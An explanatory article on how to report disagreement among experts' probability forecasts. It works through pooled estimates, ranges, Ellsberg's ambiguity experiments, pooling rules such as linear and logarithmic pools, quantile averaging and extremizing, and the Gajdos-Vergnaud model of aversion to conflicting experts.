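# Reporting Expert Disagreement in Forecasts: Pooled Estimates and Wide Ranges

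## Imprecise experts, conflicting experts and the pooled estimate

Governments, companies and research groups often ask several experts to estimate the same probability or date, such as the chance that a dam will fail or the year a technology will arrive. The experts rarely agree, so whoever writes up the result has to choose whether to publish one number for the whole panel, a range, or every expert's answer. That choice can change what a reader with money or lives at stake decides to do.

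*Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* (Gajdos and Vergnaud, 2009) uses a small example to show what a pooled estimate can leave out. A company is considering investing in a ski resort, and two climate experts predict how frequent snowy winters will be over the next thirty years. Each expert can give a single number or, if unsure, an interval.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
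| Situation A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Situation B | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Situation C | between 1/4 and 3/4 | between 1/4 and 3/4 |

If the company averages the two experts' answers with equal weight, it gets 1/2 in both situations, so a board that sees only the average cannot tell them apart. Over 30 winters, both experts in Situation A expect 15 snowy ones, while in Situation B one expects seven or eight and the other 22 or 23. If the resort needs 12 snowy winters to pay for itself, both experts in Situation A think it will, but one expert in Situation B expects it to go bankrupt.

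The obvious repair, reporting an interval, makes Situations B and C look identical even though they are very different. The interval for Situation B would run from 1/4 to 3/4. Both experts in Situation C gave that same interval, and any sensible rule should leave a unanimous answer unchanged. In Situation B, each expert claims to know the frequency and at least one of them is wrong, so the company could bring them together and ask why they disagree. In Situation C, the experts have no disagreement to resolve, because both think the evidence leaves the frequency open to the same extent.

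When there are only two experts, a report can simply print both answers, but few people will read a list of two thousand, so someone has to summarise it.

A *point estimate* is a single number for a probability, quantity or date. A *pooled estimate* is one number or distribution computed from several experts' answers, like the 1/2 in Situation B. *Imprecision* is uncertainty that an expert expresses by giving a range instead of a point. *Conflict* is difference between experts' answers. *Ambiguity* here means uncertainty about what the probability is, and it covers both imprecision and conflict. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, uses "ambiguity" more narrowly, for uncertainty that a single message can convey, and contrasts it with conflict, which requires at least two messages.

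Real panels usually show imprecision and conflict at once. In another of Gajdos and Vergnaud's cases, one expert says "between 1/4 and 3/8" and the other "between 5/8 and 3/4". The midpoints still average 1/2 and the outer limits are still 1/4 and 3/4, so neither summary distinguishes this panel from the one in Situation B. It is sometimes unclear whether two experts conflict, as when one says 0.3 to 0.6 and the other says 0.2 to 0.7. Smithson proposes two measures of conflict. The first is the distance between the midpoints of the two ranges, which is zero in this example. The second compares the two lower limits and the two upper limits, and it is positive.

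### When the answer is a date

An expert who is unsure when an event will happen can give a probability distribution over dates instead of a single year. For each year, she gives the chance that the event will have happened by then. Suppose she puts the chance at 25% by 2032, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060. Her median is 2040 and her quartiles are 2032 and 2060, with half of her probability between them. That range extends 20 years after the median but only eight years before it, which she would not convey by answering only "2040".

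Müller and Bostrom's survey *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016, first published in short form in 2014) asked experts about high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that match people across most professions. The median estimate was an even chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Each respondent has a year at which the chance reaches one half, which is that person's own median, and the survey took the median of those years. Readers who see only the pooled dates cannot tell whether the respondents clustered near 2045 or scattered from 2025 to 2100.

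Experts can seem further apart than they are because they are dating different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

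### Three things a published range can mean

A range such as "25% to 75%" can represent three different things. It may be one expert's own uncertainty, as in Situation C. It may be the spread of the middle half of the experts' best guesses. Or it may be sampling error, the margin that pollsters attach to an average because a different sample of respondents would have given a slightly different average.

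If we enlarge the ski-resort panel to 100 experts, treat them as a random sample of their profession, and take the midpoint of any interval as that expert's central estimate, the three calculations give quite different ranges.

| What the 100 experts answer | An expert's own range | Spread of central estimates | Sampling error of the average (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 1/2 | none | none | none |
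| 50 say 1/4, 50 say 3/4 | none | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| All say "between 1/4 and 3/4" | 0.25 to 0.75 | none | none |

A reader who mistook the narrow band in the middle row for the experts' uncertainty would conclude that they nearly agreed. The answers have a standard deviation of 0.25. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 0.025, and the usual 95% band extends about two standard errors to either side of the average. With 2,500 experts the band would shrink to 0.49 to 0.51, although half of them would still disagree with the other half.

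Knowing that a range comes from a single expert does not quite settle how to use it. If the reader needs one number, the midpoint is the usual choice, but Smithson shows that the right number depends on how the expert built the range. Imagine a bookmaker who believes that a gamble pays off with probability *P* and wants a profit margin *w*. His lower figure is (1 − *w*)*P*, and his upper figure is higher by *w*. Anyone who knows this can work back from the limits to his belief:

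$$P = \frac{\text{lower}}{1 - \text{upper} + \text{lower}}$$

For the range 0.3 to 0.6 the formula gives 0.43, and for 0.2 to 0.7 it gives 0.40. Both ranges have the midpoint 0.45.

Most people seem to take the middle of a range anyway. Smithson reanalysed data from 24 countries in which lay readers saw sentences containing words such as "likely" from a report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The readers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. The midpoint of a reader's own limits fell within 0.05 of the best estimate in 75.1% of cases, compared with 49.1% for the bookmaker's formula. Those readers were interpreting one message each, but if people treat a range that comes from conflicting experts in the same way, they will read Situation B as 1/2, a figure that neither expert believes.

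### Ellsberg's urns

In the standard theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, the difference between a firm probability of 1/2 and a doubtful one doesn't matter. A rational person acts as if she had one definite probability for every event, and she values two prospects equally if they have the same probabilities and the same prizes. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) poses the best-known challenge to this theory, using a couple of imaginary bets.

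Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, lay out the more famous one. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody reveals. Someone will draw one ball, and you choose between bets with a prize of $100:

| Choice | Option | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bet 1 | red | 1/3 |
| First | Bet 2 | black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
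| Second | Bet 3 | red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| Second | Bet 4 | black or yellow | 2/3 |

People typically prefer Bet 1 to Bet 2 and Bet 4 to Bet 3. Each preference is natural on its own, but no single set of probabilities is consistent with both. Preferring Bet 1 means treating red as more likely than black. Preferring Bet 4 means treating "black or yellow" as more likely than "red or yellow", which implies that black is more likely than red, because yellow is in both. Both preferred bets have known odds. Ellsberg's other problem has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People usually don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix.

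Ellsberg thought this behaviour was deliberate and orderly. In his account, many people don't expect the worst but act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply. His examples don't involve experts, but his informal definition of ambiguity, which Machina and Siniscalchi quote, lists the "unanimity" of a person's information alongside its amount, type and reliability, so the idea extends easily to expert panels. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, a 2024 paper on combining beliefs, treats it as a known result that disagreement among experts leads a decision maker to perceive ambiguity.

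Not everyone is strongly averse to unknown odds. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid off in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that summed to 2/3. The average subject was only mildly averse to ambiguity. A model in which people have a special attitude to unknown odds better explained the choices of 42.9% of the subjects, while a model in which people act on one fixed set of probabilities better explained those of 44.8%. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) also cites experiments in which the same people avoid ambiguity in some problems and seek it in others.

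Some evidence also suggests that ambiguity aversion affects people's choices more than their beliefs. In an urn task in *What I Disbelieve* (2026), participants ranked how strongly they disbelieved each proposition about the draw, instead of betting on it. Ambiguity-averse answers fell to 8.62% in one version of the task and 5.17% in another. An urn task is very different from a panel of forecasters, but if the result carries over, an expert's probability is separate from a reader's dislike of uncertain probabilities, and a forecaster who lowers the number to be safe is confusing the two.

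### Accuracy, understanding and the reader's own attitude

People who disagree about how to report a panel's forecasts are often using different criteria. One is accuracy, or how close a report comes to what later happens, which researchers can measure by scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known. Another is understanding, or what readers take away from a report, which researchers have to measure by testing readers. A third is whether a report lets a reader decide according to her own attitude toward imprecision and conflict. A pooled estimate could be the most accurate report and the easiest to understand, and still not let her do this.

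How much that failure matters depends on the reader. If the ski resort earns a million for every snowy winter above 12 and loses a million for every one below, its expected profit in Situation A is 3 million. In Situation B, for an investor who thinks each expert equally likely to be right, it is the average of a 4.5 million loss and a 10.5 million gain, which is also 3 million. If she cares only about expected profit and has to decide today, the pooled 1/2 is all she needs. If she can wait, she can find out which expert is right and build only if it is the optimist, which raises her expected profit to 5.25 million. Settling the dispute is therefore worth up to 2.25 million to her in Situation B, while in Situation A there is no dispute to settle. So even a reader who is indifferent to conflict between experts can benefit from knowing that it exists.

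Sarma and colleagues note that two decision makers who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions, since a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against innovation differently. In the published version of their paper, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2013) propose a decision rule with separate settings for dislike of imprecision and dislike of conflict. They argue that pooling forecasts before deciding rules out preferences that people have shown in experiments, and suggest this as a reason for experts to pass on more detail.

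A report may also have to name the expert behind each estimate. In the model of *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, a decision maker's attitude to ambiguity depends on which experts disagree. If the two experts she relies on most put a probability at 0.2 and 0.8, while two others both say 0.5, she becomes averse to ambiguity. If the split is instead between the two she relies on less, she may even seek ambiguity. Neither an average nor a range would show her which experts disagreed.

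## What each pooling rule keeps and what it drops

Suppose two experts forecast when an event will happen, each using a normal distribution. Expert A's distribution has a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 3 years. Expert B's has a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 8 years. A is 99.6% sure that the event will have happened by 2040, while B puts the chance at 0.6%. Several formulas can combine these forecasts into one, and their results are far apart.

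| Rule | Chance by 2040 | Median date | From 10% chance to 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 50% | 2040 | 2029 to 2067 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 56% | 2040 | 2036 to 2043 |
| Quantile averaging | 14% | 2046 | 2039 to 2053 |
| Envelope | 0.6% to 99.6% | 2032 to 2060 | 2028 to 2070 |

Another common rule, the median, needs a third expert before it differs from these.

### The linear pool

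The *linear pool* is the average of the experts' probabilities at each date. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives to the event happening by date $t$, and there are $n$ experts, the pooled probability is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

For 2040 that is the average of 99.6% and 0.6%. Weights that sum to one can replace the $1/n$ if some experts deserve more trust. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) mentions weights based on the decision maker's judgment, on a ranking of the experts, or on a preliminary test of how well they estimate.

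This is exactly the right calculation if one expert has it right, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell who is who. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum essay, defends the linear pool on these grounds. There is also an argument from axioms. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* reports, Dietrich and List proved that only linear pools meet two conditions at once: the pooled probability of an event depends on nothing but the probabilities that the experts give to that event, and a unanimous answer stays as it is. (The proof needs at least three possible outcomes.)

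Reducing the pooled curve to its median is misleading. The median is 2039.6, about two and a half standard deviations after A's centre and equally far before B's, and both experts give less than a 1% chance that the event will fall between 2039 and 2041. The median is also sensitive to the weights, because the pooled curve is almost flat in the gap between the experts. It falls in 2037 with 52% of the weight on A, and in 2046 with 52% on B. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, Weerahandi and Zidek showed in 1981 that weighted averaging is unsatisfactory for normal curves that lie far apart, as early estimates of climate change did.

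A reader learns more from seeing the whole curve, which has one hump near 2032 and another near 2060. But she still can't tell whether the experts disagree or their individual forecasts are imprecise, because a single expert who thought the event would come either very soon or a generation later could draw the same curve.

Another complaint is that linear pools are too wide. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that if every expert is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as her probabilities imply, the linear pool is underconfident by an amount that depends on how much the experts disagree. That is a good reason to narrow a pool of calibrated experts, but A and B probably aren't calibrated. Two calibrated experts could give answers as far apart as 99.6% and 0.6% in at most about one case in a hundred, because one of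 them must be wrong each time, and a calibrated expert is rarely wrong when she is that sure. If a panel often disagrees this much, some of its members are overconfident, and the linear pool's extra width is useful. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, attribute part of the linear pool's practical success to this effect.

### How much of the spread is conflict

The variance of a linear pool splits exactly into the experts' own uncertainty and the distance between them. To draw a date from the pool, pick an expert at random and then draw from her curve. If expert $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the average square of the date is the average of $\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2$. Subtracting the square of the pooled mean $\bar\mu$ leaves

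$$\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{within experts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between experts}}$$

For A and B, the within-expert part of the variance is (9 + 64)/2 = 36.5. Their means are 14 years on either side of 2046, so the between-expert part is 14² = 196. The total is 232.5, and 84% of it comes from conflict between the experts. The pool's standard deviation is about 15 years, though neither expert's exceeds 8.

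Krüger, who credits the variance formula to Wallis (2005) among others, proves that a similar split holds for many other measures of uncertainty. One of them suits yes-or-no questions, where an expert who gives a probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). For the question whether the event happens by 2040, the average variance within the experts is 0.005 and the variance between them is 0.245, so disagreement makes up 98% of the total. Anyone who publishes this share therefore has to state which question it refers to. The yes-or-no version still works if an expert gives some chance that the event will never happen, but the version for dates fails because that expert has no mean date.

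The same arithmetic explains why averaging often helps accuracy. Whatever year the event happens, the squared error of the pooled mean is smaller than the experts' average squared error by exactly the between-expert variance. If the event comes in 2050, A is off by 18 years and B by 10, so their squared errors average 212, while the pooled mean of 2046 has a squared error of 16, which is 196 less. The difference is still 196 if the event comes in 2032, as A expected, although A alone would then have been much more accurate than the pool. The more the experts disagree, the more the average improves on the typical expert, which may be why people who pool forecasts for accuracy seldom think disagreement is worth reporting.

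### Quantile averaging

*Quantile averaging* means averaging dates at each level of probability. A reaches a 10% chance in 2028 and B in 2050, so the pooled 10% date is 2039. They reach 50% in 2032 and 2060, so the pooled median is 2046. If $F_i^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the date at which expert $i$'s probability reaches $\alpha$, then

$$F^{-1}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i^{-1}(\alpha)$$

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that normal curves pooled this way always give another normal curve, with a single hump. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) explains that the pooled curve's mean and standard deviation are the averages of the experts' means and standard deviations. Here the mean is 2046 and the standard deviation is 5.5 years. The year 2040 is 1.09 standard deviations before the mean, which gives the 14%.

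The variance has fallen from 232.5 to 30.25 (5.5²). Of the 202.25 lost, 196 is the whole between-expert part, and 6.25 comes from the difference between the experts' standard deviations. So for normal curves, quantile averaging removes all of the disagreement about the central date. If B's centre moved to 2160, the pooled standard deviation would still be 5.5 years. The pooled curve also gives an 80% chance to the years from 2039 to 2053, while A gives them 1% and B gives them 19%.

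*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), makes the best-known case for averaging quantiles. They show that the quantile average always has the same mean as the linear pool but a lower variance. They see this as an advantage because linear pools are often too wide, and the quantile average did better in their data on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reaches the opposite conclusion using 49 studies of expert judgment. A statistical test rejected the accuracy of the quantile average in 28 of those studies and that of the equally weighted linear pool in two.

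Quantile averaging would make sense if every expert's curve had the right shape but was centred slightly in the wrong place. The differences between their centres would then be errors that mostly cancel out when averaged. But with two experts 28 years apart, the average of their centres has a standard error of 14 years, so even then a standard deviation of 5.5 years is far too small. The argument works better for a panel of hundreds whose errors are independent.

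In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) find mixed results across fields and propose using past data to choose a compromise between the two rules. That works for Covid deaths or electricity prices, where outcomes arrive every week or every hour, but a panel forecasting when a one-off event will happen has no such record.

One practical reason to average quantiles is that many datasets hold only a few quantiles per forecaster, as Taylor and Meng note, and a linear pool then requires someone to fill in the rest of each curve. But an expert who gives a 30% chance of "never" has no date by which they consider the event 80% likely, so the experts' 80% dates can't be averaged.

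### The median

Suppose a third expert, C, joins the panel with a centre at 2045 and a standard deviation of 5 years. C gives a 16% chance by 2040, which lies between B's 0.6% and A's 99.6%, so the median is 16%. C's probability is the middle one for every date after 2020, so the pooled forecast is the same as C's, and B's centre could move from 2060 to 2100 without changing it.

That insensitivity is the main argument for the median, since one careless or eccentric answer can't move it far. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, by Hora and colleagues (2013), describes two other advantages. Under certain conditions, taking the median probability at each date gives the same result as taking the median date at each probability, so the choice between linear pooling and quantile averaging doesn't arise. The median is also better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent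 and well calibrated.

Taylor and Meng prove that taking the median of the experts' probabilities always gives the same result as taking the median of their dates when the number of experts is odd. With only A and B there is no middle answer, so the usual convention is to take the midpoint of the two. For 2040, the midpoint of their probabilities is 50%, while the midpoint of their dates gives a probability of 14%.

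The median drops information about how far apart the experts are. The pooled forecast of A, B and C has C's standard deviation of 5 years, and it would still be 5 years if A and B agreed with C completely. A survey could restore some of that information by adding a line with the quartiles of the individual answers.

### The geometric mean of odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the *n*th root:

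$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

By 2040, A's odds are about 260 to 1 in favour and B's are about 160 to 1 against. The product of the two odds is 1.63, and its square root is 1.27, which corresponds to a probability of 56%. People also call this averaging log odds, because multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms. With more than two outcomes, the equivalent is the *logarithmic pool*, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales them to add up to 100%. In an example from the thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The logarithmic pool gives 75%, 15% and 10%, while the linear pool gives 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%.

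Supporters of the logarithmic pool like the way it treats very small probabilities. If one expert says 10%, the linear pool is about 5% whether the other says one in a thousand or one in a trillion. An expert with good grounds for such a tiny number should have more influence than that. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has checked the first bed and the other the second, and neither saw anything. Together their searches point strongly to the third bed, but the linear pool gives it only 49.98%, because each expert considers the two beds she didn't check equally likely.

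There is a more formal argument as well. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post, names as the main theoretical reason a property called *external Bayesianity*. Suppose all the experts see a new piece of evidence and agree how strong it is. A rule has this property if pooling first and then updating on the evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. Take experts at 10% and 50%, and evidence that multiplies the odds by nine:

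| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 79% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 75% | 75% |

The geometric mean has this advantage only if the experts' weights stay fixed. The expert at 50% found the new evidence less surprising than the expert at 10% did, so she should gain credibility. If the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the event were going to happen and a 10% chance otherwise, her weight should rise from 50% to 74%. With the new weights, the linear pool also gives 79% whether we pool or update first.

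*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a more damaging objection. Three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Medians would be worse, giving each event 25%, for a total of 75%. Rescaling the figures to total 100% gives each event a third, but then the pooled probability of one event depends on whether anyone also asked about the other two.

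In that example the discrepancy is less than one percentage point, but it is far larger for A and B. Pooling their odds for "by 2040 or not" gives 56%. Pooling their whole curves logarithmically gives a normal curve with a mean of about 2035.5 and a standard deviation of 4 years, which puts the chance by 2040 at 87%. Both calculations use the same experts' beliefs and differ only in how they divide up the question.

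Taking the geometric mean of odds separately for each date, as in the opening table, also removes nearly all of the disagreement, and it puts most of the probability on a decade that both experts consider unlikely. It gives 6% by 2035 and 98% by 2045, which implies a 92% chance that the event happens between those dates. A gives that decade 16% and B gives it 3%.

The essay also points out that log odds have no upper or lower limit, so one unreliable expert can move the average as far as she likes. An expert who says zero forces the pool to zero. Expected losses also scale with probability, not with log odds. If two experts put the chance of a flood at 10% and 0.1%, and the flood would cost 100 million, the expected loss is 10 million by the first estimate and 0.1 million by the second. Someone who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right should expect to lose 5.05 million. If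 she used the geometric mean of odds, she would get a 1% chance and an expected loss of about 1 million, and would turn down insurance priced at 2 million that was well worth buying.

Readers of the essay replied that the choice of pooling rule is an empirical matter, and that averaging log odds has done well on questions that have since resolved. A later section covers that record with the other scored forecasts. But a rule that does well across hundreds of separate yes-or-no questions can still be a poor way to combine two curves like A's and B's.

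### Extremizing

Some forecasters go a step further and push the pooled probability away from 50%, which they call *extremizing*. The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than one:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

With *a* = 2, a pooled 25% becomes 10% and a pooled 75% becomes 90%.

A panel's forecasts can justify a probability more extreme than any member gave. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example. Everyone starts at 50%. Two experts collect evidence separately and each report 25%, so each has found evidence that counts three to one against. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they count nine to one against, and the right answer is 10%. Any average of the two reports is still 25%. But if both experts read the same study, the evidence counts only once and 25% is correct.

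Extremizing corrects for evidence that the experts hold separately, so it is needed only when they have such evidence. A linear pool of calibrated experts is provably underconfident for the same reason. Each expert is rightly cautious given what she knows, and averaging preserves that caution even when the group as a whole knows more.

It also matters where the experts started. Suppose that the initial probability was 10%, and that independent evidence raised both experts to 25%. Each has tripled the odds, so together the odds go from 1 to 9 up to even, or 50%. Extremizing the pooled 25% with *a* = 2 would have given 10%, which is a move in the wrong direction. With starting odds $o_0$ and expert odds $o_i$, the correct combination of independent evidence is

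$$o = o_0\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{o_i}{o_0}$$

The formula above pushes away from 50%, so it is right only when 50% was a sensible place to start.

Experts can also differ because some know everything the others know and more. In a comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reader simulated experts who check the same developing situation at different times. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had checked later. The commenter thought extremizing made no sense here, because the best-informed expert already knows everything the panel knows.

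You can't tell from the reported probabilities alone whether the experts' information overlaps. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study how far a rule for pooling two experts' forecasts can fall short, in squared error, of an ideal forecaster who knows where all the information came from. If the experts' information is independent given the outcome, a rule based on log odds never falls short by more than 0.0255 on average. If their information may overlap in any way, no rule can guarantee a shortfall below 0.25. Answering 50% every time, without reading the reports, achieves the same guarantee.

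For A and B, extremizing with *a* = 2 turns 56% into 62%. Even that small change is justified only if there is reason to think they hold different evidence. There is no such reason if they have read the same papers and disagree about what the papers imply.

### The envelope

The *envelope* runs from the lowest low to the highest high. If expert $i$ gives a range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the published range is

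$$\left[\min_i l_i,\ \max_i u_i\right]$$

A's 80% range is 2028 to 2036 and B's is 2050 to 2070, so the envelope is 2028 to 2070. Its advantage is that it contains the whole range of whichever expert turns out to be right. Here, it has about a 90% chance of containing the true date under either expert's curve, compared with 80% for that expert's own range.

The envelope drops all information about what lies inside it. The years from 2036 to 2050 look as plausible as any others, although they belong to neither expert's range. A panel with 99 copies of A and one of B would have the same envelope as an evenly split panel. Adding experts can widen the envelope but never narrow it, so a large panel almost always looks more uncertain than a small one, and the most extreme answers set the limits. Since the envelope puts the probability by 2040 anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%, a reader who has to act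 must choose a figure within that range herself.

### Averaging at the wrong stage

A pooled number that is correct for the question the experts answered can still give a wrong result when used in another calculation. Suppose two engineers estimate the chance that a dam will fail in any given year if it has survived until then. One says 1%, the other says 20%, and an investor thinks each is equally likely to be right. She wants to know the chance that the dam will last ten years.

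| | Yearly risk | Ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 1% | 0.99¹⁰ = 90% |
| Engineer 2 | 20% | 0.80¹⁰ = 11% |
| Average the yearly risks, then compound | 10.5% | 0.895¹⁰ = 33% |
| Compound each forecast, then average | | 51% |

The last two rows both use a plain average of probabilities, but they differ by 18 percentage points. If one of the engineers is right and nobody knows which, 51% is the correct answer.

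Compounding 10.5% goes wrong because it treats the risk as the same every year. Each year without a failure is evidence for the engineer who said 1%. After one good year her weight rises from 50% to 55%, and the pooled risk for the second year falls to 9.5%. After nine good years she has 87% of the weight, and the risk for the tenth year is 3.4%. Someone who has only the pooled 10.5% can't make these adjustments, because the same figure could have come from two engineers who both said 10.5%. In that case 33% would be right.

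The geometric mean of odds has the same weakness. It pools the yearly risks to 4.8%, which compounds to a 61% chance of surviving ten years, but pooling the two ten-year forecasts directly gives 52%.

The investor now considers a project that costs 40 million and pays 100 million if the dam is still standing after ten years. If the dam's chance of surviving that long is 33%, she expects to lose 7 million and turns the project down. If it is 51%, she expects to gain about 11 million and goes ahead. Like the ski-resort investor, she cares only about expected profit, and the pooled yearly risk still leads her to the wrong choice.

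## Decision theory on attitudes toward conflicting experts

The dam investor cared only about expected profit, but many people would give up some profit to avoid relying on experts who disagree or who can offer only a range. *Imprecision aversion* means valuing a prospect less because the experts agree but give only a range of probabilities. *Conflict aversion* means valuing a prospect less when the experts disagree than when they agree on an equally wide range. Someone with conflict aversion would rather build the ski resort in Situation C, where both experts say "between 1/4 and 3/4", than in Situation B, where one says 1/4 and the other 3/4.

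### The Gajdos-Vergnaud model

Gajdos and Vergnaud use two separate numbers between 0 and 1 to represent a decision maker's dislike of imprecision, θ (theta), and her dislike of conflict, α (alpha). Suppose she can buy a bet that pays 1 if next winter is snowy and nothing otherwise. She values the bet in three steps.

1. She shrinks each expert's range toward its midpoint, keeping a fraction θ of its width. With θ = 1 she keeps the whole range, and with θ = 0 only the midpoint.
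2. She values the bet at the lowest probability in each shrunken range, which gives her one value per expert.
3. She averages the two values, using the least favourable weights that she allows. The gloomier expert gets a weight of (1 + α)/2, which is half if α = 0 and everything if α = 1.

If the values from step 2 are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the bet is worth

$$V = \frac{v_1+v_2}{2} - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,|v_1-v_2|$$

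Situation B has no ranges to shrink. If α is 0.6, the gloomier expert gets a weight of 0.8, and the bet is worth 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. In Situation C, a decision maker with θ = 0.3 shrinks both ranges to 0.425 to 0.575. She then values the bet at 0.425 under either expert's range, so the weights don't matter.

| Panel | Value of the bet | θ = 0.3, α = 0.6 | θ = 0.6, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
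| A: both say 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B: 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/2 − α/4 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| C: both say 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 − θ/4 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 1/4 to 3/8, and 5/8 to 3/4 | 1/2 − 3α/16 − θ/16 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 1/4 to 3/4, and 3/8 to 5/8 | 1/2 − 3θ/16 − αθ/16 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

She values Situation B below Situation C exactly when α is greater than θ. (Gajdos and Vergnaud call α itself the degree of conflict aversion. Here the term keeps its narrower meaning, so a person has conflict aversion only if α exceeds θ.)

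In the last row, the two experts' ranges have the same midpoint but different widths. Measured by the distance between midpoints, the experts don't conflict, yet α still lowers the value of the bet slightly, because the expert with the wider range has the more pessimistic worst case and gets more weight. This effect disappears if θ is zero, so whether the experts conflict depends partly on the decision maker's θ.

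A bet that pays 1 if the winter is *not* snowy is also worth 0.35 in Situation B to someone with α = 0.6, since the other expert is now the more pessimistic about the bet. Her values for the two bets add up to 0.70, but the probabilities of snow and no snow must add up to 1, so 0.35 can't be her probability of snow. If an analyst reported 0.35 as a cautious estimate, a reader who trusted it would pay up to 0.65 for the bet against snow, which is more than a neutral person would pay.

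The formula is the two-outcome version of a more general rule, which a theorem links to nine conditions on a person's choices. Seven of them adapt the conditions that Gilboa and Schmeidler set out in 1989 for a *maxmin* decision maker, who considers a set of probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected value. The other two concern the experts.

Under the *dominance* axiom, she respects conclusions that hold whichever expert she follows. If she would prefer the ski resort to a car park when both experts say 1/4, and also when both say 3/4, she must prefer it when one says 1/4 and the other says 3/4. Under the *conflict aversion* axiom, she never likes a prospect less because the experts have moved toward each other. If 1/4 and 3/4 become 3/8 and 5/8, the value of the bet rises from 1/2 − α/4 to 1/2 − α/8. The axiom also applies when the experts move so far that they swap estimates,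 so she must treat them as interchangeable. This is a strong assumption if one of them has a much better record.

### When pooling first leads to the same choices

Most organisations separate the forecast from the decision. A commission agrees on one probability or one range, and a policy maker then decides how cautious to be. Gajdos and Vergnaud ask whether this procedure can reproduce the choices of the decision maker in their model. To do so, it needs a single range for each pair of expert answers that would lead her to all the same choices if both experts had given it. When there are two outcomes and she treats them symmetrically, such a range always exists if θ is at least as large as α. If θ is smaller, some pairs of answers have no equivalent single range.

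Situation B shows why, because there she chooses as if she considered every probability within α/4 of 1/2. If both experts instead gave a range that extended a distance *h* to either side of 1/2, she would shrink that distance to θ*h*. The shrunken range matches the one in Situation B when *h* = α/(4θ).

With θ = 0.6 and α = 0.3, that gives a range from 3/8 to 5/8. With θ = 0.3 and α = 0.6, it gives a range from 0 to 1, so the commission would have to report that nothing is known, although both experts gave exact figures. If α is more than twice θ, even a range from 0 to 1 is too narrow. Pooling first therefore fails for exactly the people who have conflict aversion. For everyone else a suitable range exists, but it depends on the ratio of α to θ. The commission would therefore have to know its reader's attitudes, and two readers might need different ranges.

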